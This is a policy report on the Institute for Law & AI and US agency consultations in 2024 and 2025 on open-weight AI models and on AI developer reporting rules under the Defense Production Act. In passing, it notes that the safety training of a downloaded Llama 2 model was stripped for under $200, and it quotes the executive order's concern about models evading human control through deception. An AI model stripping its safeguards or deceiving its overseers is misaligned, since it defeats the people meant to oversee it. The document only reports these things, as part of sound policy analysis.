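# The Institute for Law & AI's Comments to US Agencies on AI, 2024 to 2025

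## How US agencies take comments on AI, and who LawAI is

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a nonprofit think tank that studies the law governing advanced artificial intelligence and advises policymakers, mainly from Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. In 2024 and 2025 the US government held three public consultations on questions close to LawAI's work. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, asked about AI models with publicly downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior. In September 2024 another part of the Commerce Department proposed requiring AI developers to report to the government, and in February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Only the reporting proposal was a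 draft of binding law, which matters a good deal for what a comment could achieve.

### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project. According to *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute's profile of itself, its roots go back to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. *Institute for Law and AI*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives 2020 as the founding year and credits the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school. The two accounts are compatible if the founders discussed the project for a year or so before setting it up.

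The Legal Priorities Project originally covered much more than AI. It described its work as legal research that mitigates existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and promotes the flourishing of future generations. Its researchers studied topics including pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions. According to LawAI, they came to see AI as the highest-priority legal challenge of the time, found little rigorous legal research on it, and dropped their other topics.

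The organization changed its name in the winter of 2023–24. On November 28, 2023, Matthijs Maas, one of the project's researchers, still used the old initials, LPP, when he announced *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*. On February 7, 2024, *Announcing the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* called the organization "LawAI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project)". So the name was at most three months old when the NTIA opened its inquiry.

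It was also small until recently. The Legal Priorities Project's *Annual Report 2022* put the core team at the equivalent of 6.1 full-time people. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records growth from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and expenses of $5.1 million, which philanthropic donors covered. Early money came largely from funders concerned with catastrophic risk. By July 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given nearly $1.2 million, according to the EA Forum entry's edit history, and Open Philanthropy at some point recommended a further $170,000.

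LawAI has one team for US law, one for EU law and one, called Legal Frontiers, for longer-range ideas such as AI agents designed to obey the law. Mackenzie Arnold, who leads the US team, clerked on a federal appeals court and researches administrative law, agency decision making and liability, according to LawAI's *Mackenzie Arnold*. Charlie Bullock, the senior policy director, works on whistleblower protection and on preemption, in which federal law displaces state AI laws. His biography at the legal publication Lawfare, *Charlie Bullock*, also lists the government's powers to gather information, the legal question the reporting proposal raises. Both men were publishing for the institute by May 2024. The annual report also lists Koji Flynn-Do as the US team's chief of staff. A more recent profile, LawAI's *Spencer Amdur*, describes a senior research scholar who litigated for the American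 Civil Liberties Union and the Justice Department before joining.

One of the US team's research programs, "Institutions and Procedures", bears directly on consultations. The team's lawyers ask what authority regulators already have to make rules, collect information and enforce the law, and what further authority they would need.

### What a comment can do

A US agency that wants the public's views publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens a docket, a public file of the notice and the comments on it. Anyone may file a comment. The filing process is much the same whatever the agency has asked, but the legal consequences vary with the type of request.

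In a request for comment, or request for information, an agency asks questions without proposing a binding rule. It may use the answers in a report or a later proposal, or not use them at all. In general, no one can sue the agency for ignoring them, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) allows court challenges only to "final agency action". In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making and must also fix rights or obligations or have other legal consequences, and a request for comment does neither.

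A commenter can hope for informal influence here. The agency has usually not committed itself to a text, so it may use a commenter's definition or evidence in its report, though this is hard to prove afterwards. LawAI had a similar experience at state level. In April 2025 it sent a California working group on frontier AI comments that recommended substantive changes, and it said it was satisfied with the final report that June. Its satisfaction may well be justified, but it does not show that LawAI's comments changed the report.

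A proposed rule is the draft of a binding regulation. Under section 553 of the APA, the agency must publish its terms or substance, let the public submit written arguments and data, consider them, and explain the final rule's basis and purpose. Courts have read this to require agencies to respond to significant comments, a duty the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A comment is significant if it gives reasons and would, if correct, undermine the proposal or require a change to it, as a comment identifying a flaw in the agency's cost estimate might. The agency need not respond to bare statements of support or dislike, however many it receives.

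The duty has force because a court can set aside a final rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that a rule fails this test if the agency entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem. A comment is often the best proof that someone pointed the problem out in time. In *Ohio v. EPA* (June 2024), the Court suspended enforcement of an air-pollution plan against the challengers largely on this ground. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of the states dropped out, and five justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not given a reasoned reply.

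A comment on a proposed rule is addressed to the agency, but a judge may also read it later. Courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. They also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency must ask for comments again before adopting a suggestion that departs too far from it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (June 2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which makes it more useful to argue that the agency lacks the power to make the rule.

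Filing a comment does not by itself give anyone the right to sue. A challenger must show a concrete injury, which an AI developer facing a reporting duty could do far more easily than a think tank. The developer could, however, generally rely on a point that the think tank had put in the docket. The agency's duty to answer comments also applies only when it issues a final rule, so an agency that lets a proposal lapse does not have to respond.

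The proposed AI reporting rule rests on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. Section 709 exempts regulations issued under the Act from the APA's rulemaking sections. Instead, it ordinarily requires agencies to allow at least 30 days for comment and to respond to the comments in writing when they publish the final regulation, so the process is similar in practice for commenters.

### The 2023 comment on benefit-cost analysis

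The institute had taken part in a federal consultation before it became LawAI. In April 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, published a draft revision of Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on how to weigh the benefits and costs of a regulation. OMB had not revised the circular since 2003, as the Institute for Policy Integrity and thirteen other organizations noted in a joint comment. OMB invited comments on the draft, although the APA does not require notice and comment for such guidance.

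The subject suited the Legal Priorities Project, which had run a writing competition in 2022 on how benefit-cost analysis should treat catastrophic risk. Winter, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, described their text as "based on a comment submitted in response to the Request for Comment". By the institute's own account, it filed a comment with OMB, but the published essay may be worded differently. Someone evidently changed the layout later, because the essay is dated June 2023 but has a running header from a statement to a Senate forum that LawAI lists under November 2023. A footnote still calls the organization the Legal Priorities Project.

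The essay welcomed the draft and asked OMB to go further. It recommended a minimum time frame for every analysis, so that agencies would at least consider long-run effects, and a definition of "important" and "likely" effects broad enough to include catastrophes of very low probability. It argued that people tend to underestimate such events, especially when they are far off. It also recommended that agencies examine by default how a rule's costs and benefits fall on different groups, including future generations, and that any regulation that might raise or lower catastrophic risk go through full review, even if it looked minor.

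The most technical recommendation concerned the discount rate, the annual percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. The 2003 circular used rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, a harm of $1 million a century from now counts as about $1,150 today; at 3 percent it counts as about $52,000, and at zero as the full million. Winter and colleagues asked OMB to consider a zero rate for irreversible harms. The usual case for discounting is that a resource available today can be invested and will grow. They argued that this doesn't hold when a regulation permits the destruction of something irreplaceable, because there is nothing left to invest.

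They also supported discount rates that decline over time and cited the British government's method. The time-preference part of that rate is ρ = δ + L, where δ is pure impatience and L is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all returns. They praised this as the right sort of risk aversion, but it is an odd example for their purpose, because adding L means that a greater danger of catastrophe raises the discount rate and gives later generations less weight.

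The most interesting part for the later debate over open-weight models is a footnote. It lists the release of the weights of transformative AI, which "may be irreversible and lead to misuse", among the irreversible outcomes that deserved better guidance. The NTIA asked the public about the same issue eight months later.

OMB issued the final circular in November 2023. It set a default discount rate of 2 percent, well below the old rates but above the 1.7 percent in the draft, and provided for declining rates, all above zero, over long horizons. Distributional analysis remained at each agency's discretion. LawAI had favored lower discount rates, which OMB had already chosen before anyone commented, but OMB did not adopt the zero rate that was the distinctive part of LawAI's advice.

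Susan Dudley, a regulatory scholar at George Washington University, argued in her comment on the draft, *OMB Draft Circular A4* (Dudley 2023), that the established system of analysis had survived changes of administration because it supplied objective evidence on efficiency. After the next change of administration, on January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version. Robinson (2025), who had also commented on the draft, records the withdrawal.

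### Executive Order 14110

Two of the three AI consultations resulted from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, but an agency still needs authority from a statute to impose duties on private companies.

The order's central term was "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control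 through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against dangerous uses.

This definition is based on capability, which makes it hard to use for a reporting duty, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it is trained. Section 4.2 therefore set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports, under the Defense Production Act, from companies developing or intending to develop such models. The companies would have to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had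 used at the time. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data center, were connected by a fast enough network, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

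Section 4.6, on models whose weights are widely available, was much more tentative. It imposed no restrictions, but gave Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, 270 days to consult the public on the risks and benefits of releasing weights and on possible policy responses, and to report to the president. Biden's officials were evidently more willing to demand information from developers than to decide whether developers should be free to publish their models.

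President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need to give notice or take comments, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. The revocation ended Biden's instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, including section 705, which lets a president gather information from industry for national defense. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review agency actions taken under the Biden order, undo any that conflicted with the new policy, and draw up an AI Action Plan within 180 days.

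## The 2024 NTIA inquiry into open-weight models

The NTIA published its questions about open-weight models on February 21, 2024, and gave the public until March 27 to answer. It received 332 comments. No filing by LawAI has turned up, and the institute's own publication list shows nothing for that month, so it may not have commented. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. It left open whether the government had the legal power to restrict them, the question LawAI was best placed to answer.

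### What the NTIA asked

NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contained nine main questions and about forty narrower ones. The executive order did not define "widely available", so the NTIA asked whether a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million, should define it. A number would be precise but not very useful, because a file that only a few hundred people hold can become available to anyone once one of them posts it.

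The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, proposed a more practical test for gated models, which users must ask permission to download. A gated model would count as widely available if approval was automatic. The center cited a tax rule under which a charity's documents are "widely available" if the public can get them freely online, regardless of how many people do. The NTIA's eventual definition covered weights that a developer had released openly to the public, by download or otherwise, and also set no numerical threshold.

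The NTIA also asked how the risks compared with those of closed models and of other software and information sources. On policy, it asked what voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms could manage the risks, as the law firm Cooley (2024) reported to its clients. More narrowly, it asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after publication, which legal measures could reliably prevent publication, and whether the order's computing threshold would remain useful.

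### LawAI's researchers in the report's notes

The NTIA responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Its first 255 notes, which cover the whole discussion of risks and benefits, cite dozens of commenters by name, but not LawAI.

The NTIA did, however, cite scholarly work by some of the institute's researchers. It made at least four citations to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, including Christoph Winter and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI. The paper argues that some highly capable models may be too risky to open-source, at least initially, and that developers could secure many of the benefits of openness in other ways. The NTIA relied on it for the claims that direct access to weights lets people strip out safety features and that the safeguards used on closed models do not reliably work on open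 ones. The NTIA also cited a 2021 article that Matthijs Maas wrote with Hin-Yan Liu on governing AI under deep uncertainty.

This is some evidence that people from LawAI influenced the discussion, but it does not establish an institutional position. Most of Seger's co-authors worked elsewhere. The closest the institute itself came to taking a position was a footnote on releasing weights in its 2023 essay on benefit-cost analysis.

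### Marginal risk

The inquiry was shaped most by the idea of marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged policymakers to adopt this test, as did other commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce.

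If a novice wants instructions for making a toxin, the marginal risk of publishing a model is the extra chance of success that a downloaded copy gives them. Publication adds little risk if a search engine supplies the same instructions or a simple trick gets them out of a closed chatbot. The added risk can be greater if the instructions are hard to find and the closed model's developer blocks the request and bans the user, because a developer can't do either with a downloaded copy. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safety training, which cost less than $200 for one version of Meta's Llama 2, according to research that the NTIA cited.

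The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or other technologies such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models already in circulation. The last condition matters mainly for restrictions, because they can do little about weights people have already downloaded. For example, Mistral, a French developer, had released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

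This sensibly avoids blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway, but each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass the test and still add up to a large increase in risk. The NTIA partly recognized this, and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

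### How much warning the government would get

The NTIA proposed to address the timing problem by watching closed models. If open models reach the same abilities some months later, policymakers can look at the best closed models to see what the public will soon be able to download. The NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway".

Commenters disagreed about the length of the gap. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that favored limits on high-risk releases, put it at about a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, while Stability AI, which publishes open models, pointed to recent gaps of eight to ten months. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Even a year and a half would be a short time for a government to detect a danger, find the legal authority and write a rule.

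The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to act before a dangerous model was released. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to get a federal permit. The argument for this approach is that if nobody can recall a model after its release, the government would be too late if it waited for proof of harm.

The Center for Data Innovation took the opposite view. It compared open models to encryption, which also has both civilian and military uses, and argued that restrictions would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness without controlling the risk. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a few programmers anywhere could write strong encryption, while GPT-4 reportedly cost around $100 million to train. Far fewer organizations could therefore replace a leading model that the United States kept closed.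 But the argument gets stronger as foreign developers catch up, because a US restriction does not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a middle position. It wanted the government to prepare export controls for models that could help design biological weapons, but did not ask for controls in 2024. This seems the most defensible of the three positions on the evidence of the time, because it didn't require proof that existing models were dangerous and would have left time to settle the legal questions before controls were needed.

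### Do export controls reach published weights?

The NTIA named export controls as one possible restriction and suggested that the government might already have the authority to impose them under the Export Administration Act, though it said it was not considering legal authority in detail. The reference to that 1979 statute was a slip, because Congress repealed nearly all of it when it passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is now the main source of the Commerce Department's powers over exports of dual-use goods and technology.

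The Commerce Department's existing export regulations mostly do not restrict openly published model weights. Section 734.3(b)(3) of the Export Administration Regulations generally excludes "published" technology and software. Under section 734.7, material is published when it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, such as when it is posted on a publicly accessible website. A developer can therefore post weights for anyone to download and share without an export license, even though people abroad will download them.

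The phrase about further dissemination leaves some doubt about the many "open" models whose licenses limit how recipients may use the weights or pass them on. A lawyer could argue that such weights are available to the public but not "published" in the regulatory sense. The license terms the NTIA asked about could therefore determine whether export law applies at all.

Commerce wrote this exclusion and could narrow it, as it already has for some published encryption software. It might not have to seek public comment first, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements. But the Act also incorporates a limit from US emergency-powers law that protects exports of "information or informational materials", and a developer could argue that model weights qualify.

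In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

Several commenters told the NTIA that a restriction on publication might also violate the First Amendment. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, devoted about eight pages of its filing to the subject (CDT, 2024). Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, filed for the Abundance Institute, compared weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They argued that weights communicate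 information to a computer and that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so.

Case law gives them some support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a licensing system for exports of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected. But the *Bernstein* court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, because the government changed its rules. Both courts also stressed that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and people can't read billions of model weights that way.

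*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) fits the object-code comparison better, and it supports both sides. The appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech even when a machine has to run it. But it upheld an order against posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Courts allow such restrictions if they serve a substantial government interest and do not burden much more speech than necessary.

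A week after the comment deadline, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. The NTIA cited his article as the opposing view. LawAI has since published work by Rozenshtein, but the article was his own and not a filing by the institute.

His conclusion looks right, since *Corley* leaves room to regulate what software does, but that does not make every restriction lawful. A rule limited to models that had shown a serious ability to help with weapons would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on every model trained above a certain amount of computation. A requirement to get approval before publishing would be the most vulnerable, because it resembles the licensing system in *Bernstein*.

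### The July 2024 report

The NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor ruled them out for the future. It found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet. It also judged that a ban would cut off research the government needed to understand the risks.

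The NTIA's alternative was to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crosses them. An appendix showed how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could make one with materials that a specialist supplier can sell without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. The NTIA offered this as an illustration and set no actual thresholds.

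The plan depended on abilities the government lacked, and the NTIA said that it could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It recommended hiring experts and, where officials had the authority, requiring audits of certain closed models, because their capabilities would indicate what open models could do later.

The NTIA also criticized the order's minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, and some biological design tools were even smaller. A monitoring system based on the order's definition would have missed some of the models most worth monitoring.

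### Federal policy since the report

The finding about weapons soon became outdated. By mid-2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had added stronger biological safeguards to their leading closed models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. By the NTIA's reasoning, this sort of warning should mark the start of the time available before open models catch up. If that takes six to eighteen months, open models of similar ability would have been due between about the end of 2025 and the end of 2026.

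The government has not responded by restricting publication, and there appears to be no general federal ban on publishing weights as of late 2026. President Trump had already revoked the order behind the inquiry, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models. The government still does some monitoring. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. But testing models after their release does not give the government the advance warning that the NTIA wanted.

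In August 2025 the Institute for Law & AI listed a research article on the subject, *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Parth Nobel, Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma. The article represents its authors' views, not necessarily LawAI's. It approaches the problem differently from the NTIA, dividing an AI system into components, from computing power to human labor, that can each be more or less open. It calls this "differential openness" and asks which combination best serves a given policy goal.

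The NTIA had also described openness as a spectrum and asked about training data and source code, but its mandate focused on the weights. The article gives policymakers more choices, such as pressing a developer to disclose its training data or test results while letting it keep the weights private. But for the narrower problem of a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, the weights are still the most important component, and the government would need a lawful way to prevent their publication.

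## The 2024 Commerce proposal to make AI developers report to the government

The NTIA wanted officials to watch closed models for early warning of what open models would soon be able to do, but the government had no regular way to get that information from developers. In September 2024 another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a rule requiring companies training the largest AI models to report to it every quarter. BIS runs US export controls and surveys industries that matter to defense. It took comments on the proposal until October 11 and appears not to have issued a final rule.

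LawAI may not have commented on the proposed rule. Its list of publications from July 2024 to February 2025 includes no filing on the rule, though the docket could hold one that the institute never posted. In October 2024, it published a signed article by its researcher Charlie Bullock, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Bullock (2024) discusses several other organizations' comments and mentions none by LawAI. The article is one institute lawyer's view of the rule, rather than an institutional position. LawAI made the same distinction when it posted its staff's comments to the California working group, including those of Weil and Arnold (2025) in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, and added that the opinions were the authors' own.

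### What companies would have had to report

The duty covered US citizens, permanent residents, companies and other organizations, as well as anyone located in the United States (Federal Register, 2024). They had to report if they carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, acquired or built a computing cluster above a certain speed, or planned to do either within six months. In practice, only very large technology companies could afford to do these things. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's working time.

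Under the proposal, a company that decided in March to start a large training run in September would have had to email BIS by April 15, because the April notice covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond if BIS wanted clarification, and could have asked for more time. It would have had to include the run again in its July notice. BIS could have learned by late spring how the company meant to protect the model from theft, months before the model existed. A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

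The questions had to cover everything the executive order listed, from training plans to red-team results. BIS could also ask about anything else, since under the text its questions "may not be limited to" these topics. But the rule did not require anyone to run red-team tests, and it did not let BIS delay a training run or block a release.

Bullock called the proposed rule a dry procedural measure that asked little more of developers than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That slightly understates the demand, because BIS could have followed the email with an unlimited set of questions on a tight deadline. He is more persuasive on why the rule mattered. Developers had already promised the government some safety information, but they decided what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS would have chosen the questions and could have enforced the answers, with possible criminal penalties.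 Bullock also expected officials to learn which information was worth collecting and what it meant, which they would need to know for any more ambitious regulation.

### The computing thresholds

A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a model at 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore uses

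6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations,

which is 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26. With 17 trillion tokens the same model would have been over it. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Had companies been free to count the pair as one, they could have trained models with twice as much computation before they had to report.

The formula also shows that computation is only loosely related to a model's size. Many recent trillion-parameter models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation. If a tenth of the parameters are active, the run in the example uses 9 × 10^24 operations, well short of the reporting threshold.

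BIS's definition of training included later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model's behavior. But BIS did not say whether to add the computation used in these stages to that of the initial training. If the company in the example followed its 9 × 10^25 operations with another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold, though neither stage would on its own. Developers have since put much more of their computation into reinforcement learning, so a final rule would have had to settle the question.

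The proposal's reporting trigger also fit poorly with its questions. Any AI training run above the threshold required a notice, whatever the model was for, but most of the mandatory questions concerned "dual-use foundation models", which BIS, like the executive order, defined by their dangerous capabilities. A company training an enormous weather model might have had to notify BIS but had little to report. A dangerous model trained below the threshold would not have triggered a notice. BIS planned to cover one group of such models, those trained mainly on biological sequence data, in a separate survey.

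For clusters, BIS kept the executive order's speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second but changed the other conditions. The machines had to be linked at over 300 gigabits per second, up from 100, and no longer had to be in a single data center. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of the time, reach the threshold speed using 16-bit numbers. About 50,000 are enough with less precise 8-bit numbers, and BIS did not say which precision to use.

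LawAI's researchers were working on the same drafting problem. In September 2024, Bullock and four colleagues published an article on the legal considerations in defining "frontier model", a common term for the most advanced AI models. In February 2025, the institute listed another article on the role of computing thresholds in AI governance. Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, and BIS expected to revise this one as the technology advanced. Because the threshold was written into the regulation, each revision would ordinarily have required another round of rulemaking.

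### Does section 705 allow continuing reports?

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and require reports from any person. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act, which expressly includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. In July 2024, Bullock and four LawAI colleagues had already published a policy report on existing legal authorities for oversight of frontier AI models.

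The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, including, by Bullock's account, one of artificial intelligence in 1994. According to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *Commerce prepares for an AI warfare future with quarterly reports*, the existing regulations didn't require anyone to respond until BIS sent out a survey. BIS sent such a survey, which was mandatory, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning the models in question. The proposed rule would instead have required companies to come forward every quarter without first receiving a survey, and it set no end date.

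According to Bullock, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected that the Act is an "emergency" statute, which the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes not directly related to defense production. Bullock acknowledged that this worry has a long history. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses.

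Bullock replied that nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion or confines the Act to increasing defense production. He also pointed to the Act's definition of "national defense", which Congress has widened to include homeland security, energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. He thought critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would find it much harder to show that it was illegal.

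Bullock has the better textual argument. Section 705 provides for regulations, reports and recordkeeping, which suit a continuing duty at least as well as a single survey, and it does not require an emergency. A later House bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), offers some indirect support. It would let presidents invoke the Act's powers over contracts only in a declared emergency or disaster. There would be little reason to add that condition if the whole Act were already limited to emergencies.

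Bullock's historical examples give his argument weaker support. He noted that presidents had used the Act to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to stop Chinese companies from acquiring stakes in US semiconductor firms. These cases show that the Act covers much more than weapons production, but they relied on other powers in the Act, so they do not show that section 705 authorizes permanent reporting.

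The harder question is whether each piece of information BIS wanted had enough to do with national defense. BIS argued that defense manufacturers would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them and whether it should encourage more. That is an ordinary reason for an industrial survey. BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, where an accident could kill someone. It wanted test results on biological weapons for a less direct reason, to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might misuse the models. The definition of national defense includes homeland security, which probably covers that too.

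The open-ended list of questions was the part of the rule most vulnerable to legal challenge. BIS's definition of red-teaming included tests for "discriminatory outputs", for example, which have no obvious link to defense. A company could have contested a question about such tests without attacking the whole rule. Courts no longer defer to agencies on ambiguous statutes, but the words "in his discretion" would still have left the president a good deal of room to decide what information was appropriate.

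### What the commenters wanted changed

BIS had asked in particular how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the sensitive data, and where it should set the thresholds. According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and handle the answers securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

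The schedule mattered because each notice covered only the next six months. Quarterly notices would have overlapped, so BIS would have heard twice about any run that a company had planned well in advance. Anthropic's twice-yearly notices would have covered the year without overlap, but BIS could have missed a run that a company planned and began between two deadlines. Under the Chamber's schedule, half of each year would have fallen outside the advance notices unless BIS also lengthened the planning period to 12 months. A cluster at the reporting threshold, working at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, so BIS might have learned of a new model only after the company had released it.

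The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, made a better proposal in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). It recommended basing reporting frequency on the typical length of large training runs and requiring extra reports on significant unexpected developments. A fixed schedule, even a quarterly one, could leave BIS waiting weeks to learn that a model had shown a dangerous ability halfway through training.

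OpenAI's request conflicts with the freedom Bullock wanted BIS to have to change its questions as AI advanced. Standard questions would have been easier for companies to prepare for and would have given BIS comparable answers. Limiting the questions to national security would have put the rule on firmer legal ground. But officials in 2024 could not have written a list that would still be adequate two years later. BIS could have met both concerns with a standard set of questions and the right to add others if it explained their connection to defense.

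Even some supporters thought the rule needed a stronger legal basis. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the reporting requirements and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. Bullock also said a statute would be ideal. Such a law would have removed most of the doubt about section 705, and a new president could not have revoked it unilaterally.

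### The rule's fate and Bullock's forecast

Bullock ended his article, last edited on October 30, 2024, by predicting that BIS would probably adopt an amended version of the rule "in the near future". Earlier in the article, he wrote that reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped the rule. Donald Trump won the presidential election on November 5 and revoked the executive order behind the rule on his first day in office.

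BIS seems to have let the proposal lapse, as there is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal. Bullock was therefore wrong about the likely outcome, though he had identified what could prevent it. He could have given that caveat more weight, since the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order and BIS had only 101 days between the comment deadline and the inauguration. He also predicted that developers were unlikely to sue, but neither that prediction nor his reading of section 705 was tested.

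BIS had relied on Executive Order 13603 of 2012 as well as the revoked order. The 2012 order delegates presidential powers under the Act to the Commerce Department and other agencies, and the Congressional Research Service still treated it as operative in August 2026. A later administration could propose AI reporting again on the same basis, as long as section 705 remains in force.

### The limits of the Act

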